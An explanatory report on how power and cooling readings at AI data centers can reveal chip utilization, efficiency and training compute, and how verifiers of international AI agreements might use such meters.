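# What electricity and cooling readings from AI data centers reveal about hardware efficiency

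## Power, heat and efficiency in an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and a large training run uses thousands of GPUs for a few days to several months. The electricity these chips draw rises and falls with what they compute, so researchers have proposed using power meters to check from outside how much AI training a site does.

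The operator is the company or state body that runs the data center, and the verifier is an outside party that checks the operator's claims. A verifier with a meter might hope to learn how hard the chips work (their utilization), which product family they belong to (their chip generation), how a training run divides its work among them (its parallelism strategy) and how long the run lasts. Multiplying the run's duration by its average power gives the energy it consumed. The other three largely determine hardware efficiency, which is how much useful arithmetic the operator got for that energy.

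### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity enters a large site at a substation, at 13.8 kilovolts in the layout that *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes, and reaches the processor at about one volt. On the way it passes through switchgear, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS, batteries and converters that bridge grid outages), and power distribution units (PDUs) that split it among rows and racks (cabinets of servers). Inside each rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, often at 48 volts according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026). Regulators on each circuit board then lower the voltage to the level the chips require.

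Every power conversion turns some of the energy into heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators on the boards. Combined, these losses leave 77–85% of the energy for the chip, not counting the energy used for cooling. The largest loss happens on the circuit board, downstream of almost every place where a verifier could put a meter.

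A meter can sit at any of several points along this path, and each position lumps different things together.

| Where the meter sits | What its reading adds together |
|---|---|
| Grid connection (a facility meter) | Every job on every server, plus cooling, conversion losses, lighting, and any battery that is charging or discharging |
| UPS output or row PDU | All the racks in a hall or row, plus any cooling equipment on the same circuit |
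| Rack PDU | All the servers in one rack, with their ordinary processors, memory, fans, storage and network gear |
| Server supply | One server, usually with several GPUs |
| The GPU's own sensor, or a current probe clamped around its supply cable | One GPU |

Measurements lower in the table are more detailed but cover less hardware. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. One facility meter can cover a cluster that size, but measuring each GPU with its own probe would require 16,000 probes. The GPU's built-in sensor is the cheapest source of fine detail, but it reports through software on the operator's machines, which is awkward for a verifier who is unwilling to trust the operator.

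Engineers often combine power readings from different points in a data center. The experiments in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) used GPU readings taken every second through NVIDIA's management software, and rack-meter readings taken every 20 seconds and every minute, which the cloud company Nebius supplied. They still needed a model to estimate rack power from GPU power, because the rack also powers processors, network equipment and storage.

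Wiring can also make a reading misleading. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory through the power distribution unit (PDU) in its rack. A second PDU in the same cabinet powered the water-cooled door on the back of the rack, so adding the two PDUs' readings would have counted cooling as computing. The server never drew more than about 8.5 kilowatts, even under a stress test of GPUs, processors and memory at once, although its manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kilowatts. A verifier who multiplies the number of servers by their rated power will overestimate their power draw, in this case by about a fifth.

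### Heat, cooling and PUE

Almost all the power that a supercomputer draws leaves the site as low-grade heat (Jadhav and Liu, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, 2026), so cooling data provide a second record of the IT load, the power that servers and network equipment draw. "Cooling data" can refer either to the heat that the coolant carries away or to the electricity that pumps, fans and chillers use to move it. The heat can be calculated from the coolant's flow rate, temperature rise and heat capacity. For example, water flowing at one litre per second and warming by 10 °C removes about 42 kilowatts. The electricity used for cooling depends on the weather as well as on the computers.

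Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a public record of both power and heat. Jadhav and Liu analyzed a year of its data at ten-minute intervals and found that waste heat closely tracked IT power. But waste heat averaged around 9 megawatts and IT power about 12, so a verifier would want to calibrate the cooling-water readings against an electrical meter before using them to measure power.

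Cooling power also lags the IT load and smooths out its changes, because water, metal and air take time to warm up. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, model cooling power as a copy of the IT load that starts to respond after 90 seconds and then closes most of the remaining gap over one to a few minutes (time constants of 60 seconds for air handling and 120 for chillers). With those values, a power cycle that repeats every three seconds appears in the cooling power at less than 1% of its original size, while a change that lasts for hours appears nearly whole, a few minutes late. Chaudhary and colleagues took the parameters from earlier literature and have not checked them against metered cooling, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the delay and smoothing follow from basic physics. Where a site stores cold water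 or another thermal reserve, storage and supervisory control can also decouple part of the cooling demand from short changes in IT load, according to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026).

The standard measure of the overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy of the IT load over the same period. Cooling and upstream electrical losses account for 1 − 1/PUE of the total, or 9–17% for a PUE of 1.1–1.2. Frontier's PUE ranged from 1.03 to 1.10 and rose when the machine was less busy, because pumps and fans have a minimum power draw. Chaudhary and colleagues assume a much less efficient facility, with IT equipment at 60% of the load, which implies a PUE of about 1.67. A facility reading of 100 megawatts could therefore correspond to 60 megawatts of computing or 95.

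At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Adam Wierman of the California Institute of Technology said that PUE is fairly simple to measure but open to manipulation. PUE can also mislead without manipulation, because fans inside a server count as IT load. Suppose a site uses 100 units of IT energy, including 10 for server fans, plus 10 units of overhead. Its PUE is 110/100, or 1.10. If liquid cooling cuts fan energy to 2 units and adds 3 units of overhead, total energy falls to 105 units, but PUE worsens to 105/92, or 1.14.

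### One step of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of nearly identical steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which each accelerator runs a batch of training data through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors in those predictions to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the errors. The accelerators then exchange and combine their gradients so that they all have the same result. An optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, then updates the parameters.

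Large models are usually trained synchronously, which means that no accelerator can begin the next step until the slowest has finished the current one. Thousands of chips therefore compute and wait together. Because computing takes more power than waiting, their power draw rises and falls once per step. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that this cycle typically lasts three seconds, with a longer pause every ten to twenty minutes while the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart after a failure.

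Communication between GPUs can take up a large part of each training step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured five models in production on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of the step for one model and up to 55% for another. The share depends largely on how the operator spreads the work across GPUs, and there are three main ways to do this.

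Data parallelism gives each accelerator, or each group of accelerators, a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. The copies have to combine their gradients at every training step.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among several accelerators. The accelerators must merge their partial results several times per layer, and they usually cannot compute while doing so.

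Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive groups and places each group on a different accelerator. The accelerators pass small slices of the batch from one to the next. Some accelerators sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and engineers call these periods bubbles.

Large runs usually combine pipeline, tensor and data parallelism, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) lists as hybrid parallelism. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in two ways, both with four data-parallel copies. The first used four pipeline stages and four-way tensor splitting, and the second used two stages and eight-way splitting. The pattern of traffic between GPUs visibly differed, even though the chips and the model were the same. A power meter doesn't measure traffic, so it can detect such a difference only through changes in when the GPUs compute and when they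 wait.

### MFU, utilization and FLOP per joule

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of training compute. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the useful arithmetic that a training run achieves, as a share of the chips' peak rate:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. Training a conventional model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 420 billion FLOP per token. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so if each GPU processes 900 tokens a second, the MFU is 38%.

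*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), gives 35–50% as the healthy range for utilization and reports an average of about 20% across a collection of the company's own clusters. It also shows that an honest operator can give a verifier a figure for model FLOPs utilization (MFU) that is off by a factor of two. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips indicated 26%, because the training software had miscounted the arithmetic of an unusual model design.

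Unlike MFU, the "GPU utilization" in ordinary monitoring software measures the share of time during which the chip is running any program. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, ran nearly 3,000 short training jobs on six types of GPU. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilization read 100% in every job, including those that handled one training example at a time and reached an MFU of about 1%. Across the six types, the one-example jobs still drew around 60% as much power as jobs with 128 examples at a time, although they did useful arithmetic at less than a twentieth of the rate.

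Outside that extreme, Enskat and Wiesner found that power rises roughly linearly with MFU. The slope ranges from 1.2 watts per percentage point on the MI210 to 4.5 on NVIDIA's A100, so converting watts into MFU requires knowing the chip. Even then, using one line per GPU type gave an average error of about 10% in predicted power. Using separate lines for each number format and batch size cut the error to about 1%, but an outside party would not normally know those settings.

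Planners use "utilization" differently, to mean the share of installed capacity in use. Chaudhary and colleagues measure it as the share of servers that have a job. In their reference case, a simulated 10-megawatt facility, a busy server draws an average of 2.5 kilowatts of its rated 3.5, so the site would draw about 7.1 megawatts with every server occupied. Its utilization could then be 100% by occupancy, 71% by power and, if the training software is good, 40% by MFU.

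FLOP per joule is the measure of hardware efficiency that matters most for power readings. It equals MFU times the peak arithmetic rate, divided by power. Latif and colleagues' eight-GPU server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a language model. Assuming an MFU of 40%, it performed about 400 billion useful FLOP per joule. Measured at the grid connection of a site with a PUE of 1.1, the figure would be about 360 billion, so FLOP per joule is hard to interpret without knowing where the power was measured. Multiplying FLOP per joule by the energy on a bill gives an estimate of training compute.

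A server can draw more power and still be more efficient. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with the same number of passes through the data. With small batches, the server drew 4.7 kilowatts and used 123 kilowatt-hours over nearly 27 hours. With large batches, it drew 6.3 kilowatts but finished in just over five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. Both runs did the same useful arithmetic, so FLOP per joule rose about fourfold with large batches, while power draw rose by a third.

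### How often a meter reads

How much detail of a load curve a meter records depends on its sampling rate and its integration window. The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). The integration window is the time over which the meter averages each reading. Some instruments do almost no averaging and return the value at a single instant. Both kinds of reading occur on the same NVIDIA chip. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the counter for matrix arithmetic averages over its whole collection window, while the clock-speed reading gives the speed at one instant, though it can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second.

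To register a cycle, a meter must take more than two readings during it, a minimum known as the Nyquist limit. Ten readings a second are enough for any cycle slower than 5 Hz.

A hypothetical accelerator draws 1,000 watts while computing for 0.8 seconds, then 200 watts while waiting for 0.2 seconds, and repeats. A meter that reads ten times a second records eight high values and two low ones per cycle, which is enough to recover both the cycle's length and the split between computing and waiting. A meter that takes one instantaneous reading per second samples the same point in every cycle, so it shows either a constant 1,000 watts or a constant 200. If the cycle instead lasts 1.05 seconds, this meter records a slow wave with a 21-second period that isn't present in the actual power draw, an error engineers call an alias. With the original one-second cycle, a meter that averages over each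 second shows a constant 840 watts. A meter that averages over an hour also gives 840 watts, and although its single reading doesn't reveal the 3,600 cycles, it gives the correct energy use of 0.84 kilowatt-hours.

Averaging power readings preserves total energy but hides short cycles. In simulations by Chaudhary and colleagues, minute averages of a second-by-second load curve matched a separate minute-scale model to within 0.35% in the mean, but no longer showed the seconds-long training cycle. Slower patterns need less frequent readings, though sometimes more frequent than one would expect. In a rack power trace used by Jensen and colleagues, the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds. A meter must take a reading at least every 11 seconds to capture that pattern, so rack meters like those at Nebius, which take one every 20 seconds, would miss it.

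### What operators guard

Latif and colleagues observe that companies released less data on their hardware and metered energy once AI became a product rather than an academic pursuit, partly because the details of running the hardware had become a possible competitive advantage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers on disclosure, found that training compute is among the topics companies are most opaque about. But the four quantities a verifier might look for differ greatly in how secret they are.

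Chip generation is the hardware detail most often made public, since both sellers and buyers advertise it. The power draw of a rack is often public too. NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin racks, for example, draw 190–230 kilowatts. Operators are more careful about disclosing how many chips of each kind they have at each site and which model they are training there, because a competitor could use that information to work out their costs and future capacity. Operators in countries under chip export controls also have a legal reason not to disclose it.

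The length of a training run sometimes becomes public. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed how long its final training run took and what hardware it used. Duration, combined with the number and type of chips, gives the approximate size of a run, and a rival who could watch a run in progress could roughly estimate when to expect the product. A run that takes longer than its hardware should need may also indicate how often that hardware fails, because each failure sends the run back to its last checkpoint.

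Pedersen and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of utilization is worth millions of dollars across a large fleet. A developer can inadvertently reveal its utilization by publishing both its compute and energy use. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours, which works out to 220–290 billion FLOP per joule. Anyone who knows which chips it used can turn that into a rough estimate of model FLOP utilization (MFU). In 2025 AI21 no longer disclosed either figure, and only IBM and the enterprise-software firm Writer published both.

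Parallelism methods are largely public. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, covers DeepSeek's pipeline schedule DualPipe and its rivals. Companies generally don't disclose which combination they use for their current models, though the choice can greatly affect efficiency. A tuning tool by Li and colleagues raised training throughput by up to 36% over a widely used framework by changing only the configuration. Their production measurements came from a partner company, and they left out the names of all five models for confidentiality.

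## Who asks for data-center power readings, and how secret they are held to be

Much of the interest in power meters comes from researchers who study how countries could verify compliance with an international agreement on AI. Suppose two governments agree not to train any model using more than a set number of FLOP. Each will want evidence that the other is complying, but neither will want to reveal its models, training data or code. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams suggested power readings as part of that evidence, but they would put the meter in different places and use it to answer different questions.

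### Searching for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data center, including energy monitoring. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. The reading would cover a whole site. The verifier would convert it into an approximate number of FLOP, then judge whether the site is larger than the agreement allows or uses more energy than its operator's reports imply.

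Wasil and colleagues expect coarse readings to expose only large violations, and they call the method plausible in theory but unproven in practice. As precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison needed only a rough relationship between energy and output, but checking a treaty limit in FLOP requires a rate for converting energy into computation, and that rate changes quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a megawatt-hour supports roughly four times as much computation on chips that are three years newer.

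The search matters because nobody knows where all the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

They would look through a utility's records for customers whose load is high, continuous and flat, since the load of most commercial buildings varies a lot over the day. The utility's meters are already in place. The search would need several readings a day, because a monthly total can't distinguish a flat load from one that peaks every afternoon.

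Many other customers fit the pattern. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. At 1 megawatt, a data center's load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and at 100 kilowatts it is hard to pick out among millions of American commercial customers.

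Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load cannot identify a site as an AI data center. They value electricity records mainly as a complement to satellite images, which work well for large sites because the cooling equipment is easy to see. In the one study they rely on, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power, so using both kinds of evidence narrows the list of suspected sites more than using either alone.

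Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found power monitoring of this kind in five, including those by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. They did not find it in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which proposes putting power sensors inside data centers that the verifier already knows about.

### Checking a declared site

Once a verifier knows where a site is, power readings can help check the operator's claims about it. The easiest claim to check is that the chips are switched off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if an agreement required a shutdown, the verifier could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, provided the verifier also knew about any on-site generators.

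Counting chips by their power draw is harder. In what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, the verifier calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and compares that with the actual draw. An excess suggests undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI with other computing.

The expected power draw is uncertain even for a site with only one kind of chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, which is close to the server's rated power. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip. The server that Latif and colleagues metered never drew more than about 1.06 kilowatts per chip. If a site declares 10,000 H100s and its IT load is 12 megawatts, the declared chips could account for the whole load at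 1.3 kilowatts each, but at 1 kilowatt each there would be room for 2,000 undeclared chips.

A verifier may also want to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Scher and Thiergart consider using power draw as a proxy for how hard the chips work, which often differs between the two. They are unsure how closely power tracks utilization, especially if the operator is trying to deceive. They suggest that a government could disguise training in a way that slows it by perhaps 20%, an illustrative figure they think such a government could tolerate.

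Their remedy is to record a baseline. The operator runs an approved workload, such as a particular model answering queries on a particular cluster, while an inspector reviews the code and measures the chips' power draw and network traffic. From then on, the inspector needs only the measurements. If they drift too far from the baseline, or the operator introduces a new kind of workload, the inspector asks to see the code again.

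Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years, although mass-producing the sensors could take many months of that time. They base this on earlier studies that classified computing jobs from similar measurements, but the operators in those studies weren't trying to fool anyone. It is also unclear how much the measurements vary between runs of the same workload, and large variation would make workloads harder to identify.

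Baker and colleagues would attach sensors to the chips to log power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Their aim is compute accounting, which means checking that the work an operator declares adds up to nearly everything the chips did. Computers that the verifier trusts would rerun random segments of the declared training to confirm that it happened as described, and the sensors would show whether the chips also did undeclared work. If they did, the declared jobs might look unnecessarily slow, the chips might use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power draw might differ from what the verifier expected.

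It is hard to know how much power the declared jobs need. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU and the corresponding power draw from a workload and a cluster's specifications as an unsolved problem. Recomputation makes this harder, because training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer reports a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The extra arithmetic also uses energy, so a verifier would have to decide whether an unexplained third of the total was recomputation or undeclared work.

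Precision also depends on the number of sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that small error margins may require one sensor for every AI chip in a data center, which would mean making and installing millions of them. A verifier willing to accept larger errors could use one per server rack. They consider this kind of monitoring, even at its best, suitable mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing.

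The four teams write more about access than about instruments, so the reading frequencies in this table are inferred from what each conclusion would require.

| Proposal | Where the meter sits | Who controls it | How often it would have to read | What the verifier would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | On the grid supply to a whole site | The grid's operator, or the government doing the monitoring | Seldom, since a total is enough | Roughly how much computing the site does, and whether it exceeds a limit |
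| Koopmanschap and Barten | On the utility's connection to each customer | The utility | Several times a day | That a large, steady load exists, though not that it is AI |
| Scher and Thiergart | At the site's supply, or at the chips | Inspectors would take the chip readings | Occasionally to check the number of chips, continuously to compare with a baseline | That there are no undeclared chips, or that an approved workload is running |
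| Baker and colleagues | At each chip or rack | Both sides would vet the device | At least once a second or so, to follow individual training steps | That declared work accounts for nearly all the computing |

### How intrusive a power reading is

Scher and Thiergart call power consumption a "non-invasive" measure because a verifier can collect it with little access to what the chips are running. Code, by contrast, can expose a model's parameters and design, which they think could become some of the most sensitive information a government has. They expect power readings to look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity.

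Power monitoring isn't the only alternative to reading code, however. Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the network bandwidth between small groups of chips, so that the groups can serve users but can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the limits without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think these limits would be harder to defeat than power monitoring, although they would require more physical access to the site.

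Wasil and colleagues sort their verification methods by whose consent the verifier needs. They class energy monitoring as needing no approval from the country under suspicion, but such a method can still be intrusive. One version they describe relies on espionage, and they warn that using national intelligence services can be unnecessarily invasive and infringe on sovereignty. The only method they recommend as less intrusive is satellite imagery, which they suggest using to confirm intelligence reports.

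According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring electricity records requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an adversary, while satellites can be used without anyone's cooperation. They leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, so they do not judge how willing a country or company would be to hand over the records.

Baker and colleagues favor sensors for other reasons, mainly that a verifier could add them to existing chips and design them for security. They treat intrusion as a serious risk, because a device close to the chips could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. To guard against this, all parties could agree on one simple, open design. The operator could oversee the devices' manufacture, scan them and take a random sample apart. It could also physically limit what they transmit, in many cases by keeping them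 off the internet.

The verifier worries instead that the operator will tamper with the devices. Baker and colleagues suggest a supply chain that the verifier trusts and tamper-evident enclosures. They add that an operator may find it easier to trust a third party than a rival government.

The readings that require the least access also provide the weakest evidence. Baker and colleagues class identifying workloads from power draw as a supplementary method, too coarse to fully achieve any of their verification goals. Scher and Thiergart would strengthen it by giving inspectors temporary access to code, and they suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. Such measures would remove much of the advantage of power readings, which is that they require little access.

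### Annual energy reports in the European Union

The European Union already collects energy figures from data centers, for reasons unrelated to arms control. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive introduced the requirement, and Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364 sets out what operators must report. The rules cover sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand, or roughly 500 H100s at 1 kilowatt each. That is a twentieth of the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection starts to be reliable. But operators declare their own sites, and the directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense and civil protection.

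Each year, operators report figures including total energy, IT equipment energy, water use and reused waste heat. A verifier could not tell from an annual total when a training run began or ended.

The public sees only figures aggregated for each member state and for the EU as a whole. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep data on individual sites confidential, on the grounds that this information affects the commercial interests of owners and operators.

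A commercial interest in secrecy doesn't show that a competitor could work out a site's hardware efficiency. The reported figures reveal its PUE but not its FLOP per joule. Operators don't have to report how many FLOP their training runs took, which is the figure that made AI21's energy use informative. A site's annual total also covers every job that ran there. A competitor would learn more from that total about how large the site is and how fast it is growing.

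The scheme that Baker and colleagues propose involves efficiency more directly, because a verifier must estimate a declared job's MFU to calculate how much power it should draw. They define confidentiality chiefly as the protection of models, data and code. A company with a large fleet would probably want to keep its MFU confidential too. Their design allows for this, because the analysis would run on secured computers and the operator could monitor and restrict what information leaves them.

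## Estimating training compute from total energy

The least detailed reading a verifier can get from a meter is the total energy a site used over some period. Converting that total into FLOP requires assumptions about factors the meter doesn't record, including which chips did the work, what number format they used and how efficiently they ran.

### From joules to FLOP

There is a standard way to estimate training compute without a meter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak arithmetic rate, the duration of training and the utilization. An outside party may know neither the number of chips nor how long they ran. But dividing the IT energy by the power each chip draws gives the chips' total running time, which is the number of chips times the duration.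 Putting that into the formula gives:

training compute = (site energy ÷ PUE) × peak FLOP per joule × MFU

Peak FLOP per joule is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by the power drawn by the chip and its share of the rest of the server. Engineers often call it "FLOPS per watt", which is the same quantity because a watt is one joule per second. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) notes that such figures can describe either a theoretical peak or the sustained rate on a particular task. The identity uses the theoretical peak because a sustained figure already includes the chip's inefficiency, and multiplying it by MFU would count that inefficiency twice.

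The verifier measures only the site energy directly. The operator can supply the PUE, though the verifier may not trust it. Since PUE cannot fall below 1, a verifier who wants only an upper limit on compute can set it to 1. The peak rate is on the manufacturer's data sheet, but the verifier must know the chip and the number format to look it up. Power per chip has to come from tests on similar servers.

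MFU is the hardest term to estimate. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for language models, which makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of three even if every other term is exact. Power readings do little to narrow this range, because a chip can draw most of its usual power while doing little useful arithmetic.

The identity also assumes that all the energy went into the training run. But a site's total also includes inference, idle servers and experiments that the developer later abandoned. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving abandoned experiments out of a model's official training compute. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which uses the same relationship to estimate energy and carbon emissions from FLOP, leaves them out too, because developers often don't disclose them. An estimate based on an honest operator's meter can therefore be higher than the compute the operator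 declares.

### Measuring the power of an H100 server

The measured value for the power term comes from the eight-GPU server that Latif and colleagues metered at Brookhaven. They trained the image classifier with 200 passes through 50,000 small pictures at each batch size, and they trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about images. They also measured the server while it was idle and while it ran programs designed to stress the hardware as much as possible.

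| Workload | Median power | Average GPU utilization | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| Image classifier, 512 pictures per batch | 4.68 kW | 36% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| Image classifier, 4,096 pictures per batch | 6.26 kW | 77% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 93% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| Stress test of GPUs | 7.97 kW | 100% | 1 hour | 8 kWh |
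| Stress test of GPUs, processors and memory | 8.43 kW | 100% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

The highest of these medians is about 8.4 kilowatts, or 1.05 kilowatts per GPU. Using the server's 10.2-kilowatt rating instead would understate the chips' running time, and therefore the compute, by about 18%.

One server may not represent a large cluster. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined the Brookhaven data with published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers of the same type. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on 64 servers drew an average of 7.67 kilowatts per server, close to the 7.79 they calculated for the Llama run at Brookhaven. So 1.05 kilowatts per GPU is slightly high for sustained training, and 0.97 would be closer.

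Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts a server's power from the arithmetic assigned to it in each training step. Its average error was about 11%, compared with 27–37% for estimates based on rated power. Power per server still varied widely for some jobs. Fine-tuning one 70-billion-parameter model drew an average of 7.7 kilowatts per server on eight servers but only 5.9 kilowatts on 64 servers, where the job lasted about two minutes.

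The image classifier shows how badly the identity can fail when the assumed MFU is wrong. Anyone assuming the same MFU for both runs would estimate four times as much compute for the small-batch run, although both did the same amount of arithmetic. Even the large-batch estimate would be several thousand times too high. Newkirk and colleagues' figure for the arithmetic in each batch implies about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for either run, but at an assumed MFU of 40%, the identity would convert 30 kilowatt-hours into about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. No competent developer would train a large language model that inefficiently, but energy readings alone aren't enough to rule it out.

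### An illustrative 100-megawatt site

Suppose a hypothetical site draws a constant 100 megawatts for 90 days, has a PUE of 1.2 and runs only training jobs, all on H100s.

1. The site uses 100 million watts × 7.8 million seconds, or 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules (216,000 megawatt-hours).
2. Dividing by the PUE leaves 6.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of IT energy.
3. At 1.05 kilowatts each, the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second comes to about 940 billion FLOP per joule.
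4. Multiplying the IT energy by this figure gives 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips run at their peak rate throughout.
5. At an MFU of 40%, the result is 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The site would hold about 79,000 H100s. With an MFU of 20% to 60%, the estimate would range from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A different chip or number format changes the answer more. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would do about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per joule, though any particular chip may do better or worse. Erben and colleagues say that chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The table assumes that they draw the same power in both formats.

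| Chips and number format | At peak rate | At 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Two years newer, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Two years newer, 8-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The same total energy could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (H100s, 16-bit, 20% MFU) to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP (newer chips, 8-bit, 60% MFU), a 15-fold range. Knowing both the chip and the number format narrows the range to threefold.

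Erben and colleagues report that training in 32-bit and 16-bit formats produces models of nearly equal capability for the same number of FLOP. If the same holds for 8-bit training, a verifier concerned with capability should count 8-bit operations in full, even though each one is less precise.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the limit being checked. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra obligations. The illustrative site would pass that threshold in about four days with H100s at 40% MFU, and in little more than a week at 20%. A verifier could therefore be confident that the site could have exceeded the threshold many times over in 90 days, but couldn't tell whether the site had stayed below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

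### Running the identity backwards

If the operator also declares its training compute, a verifier can solve the identity for efficiency instead:

average FLOP per joule = declared compute × PUE ÷ site energy

If the operator of the illustrative site declares 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that works out to about 370 billion FLOP per joule. Dividing this by the H100's peak of 940 billion FLOP per joule gives an MFU of 39%. If the chips were two years newer, the same declaration would imply an MFU of 15%. An outsider therefore needs to know which chip the site uses to work out the MFU, though the chip model is often public.

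By the same conversion, AI21 Labs' 220–290 billion FLOP per joule would correspond to an MFU of 23–31% if the company had used only H100s drawing 1.05 kilowatts each and if its energy figure excluded cooling.

FLOP per joule is total FLOP divided by total energy, so it comes out the same whether the meter records energy every second or once a year. Other work on the same meter does obscure it. If a third of the energy went to inference, the calculated efficiency of training would be a third too low. Rounding the readings or reporting them in broad bands would also obscure it.

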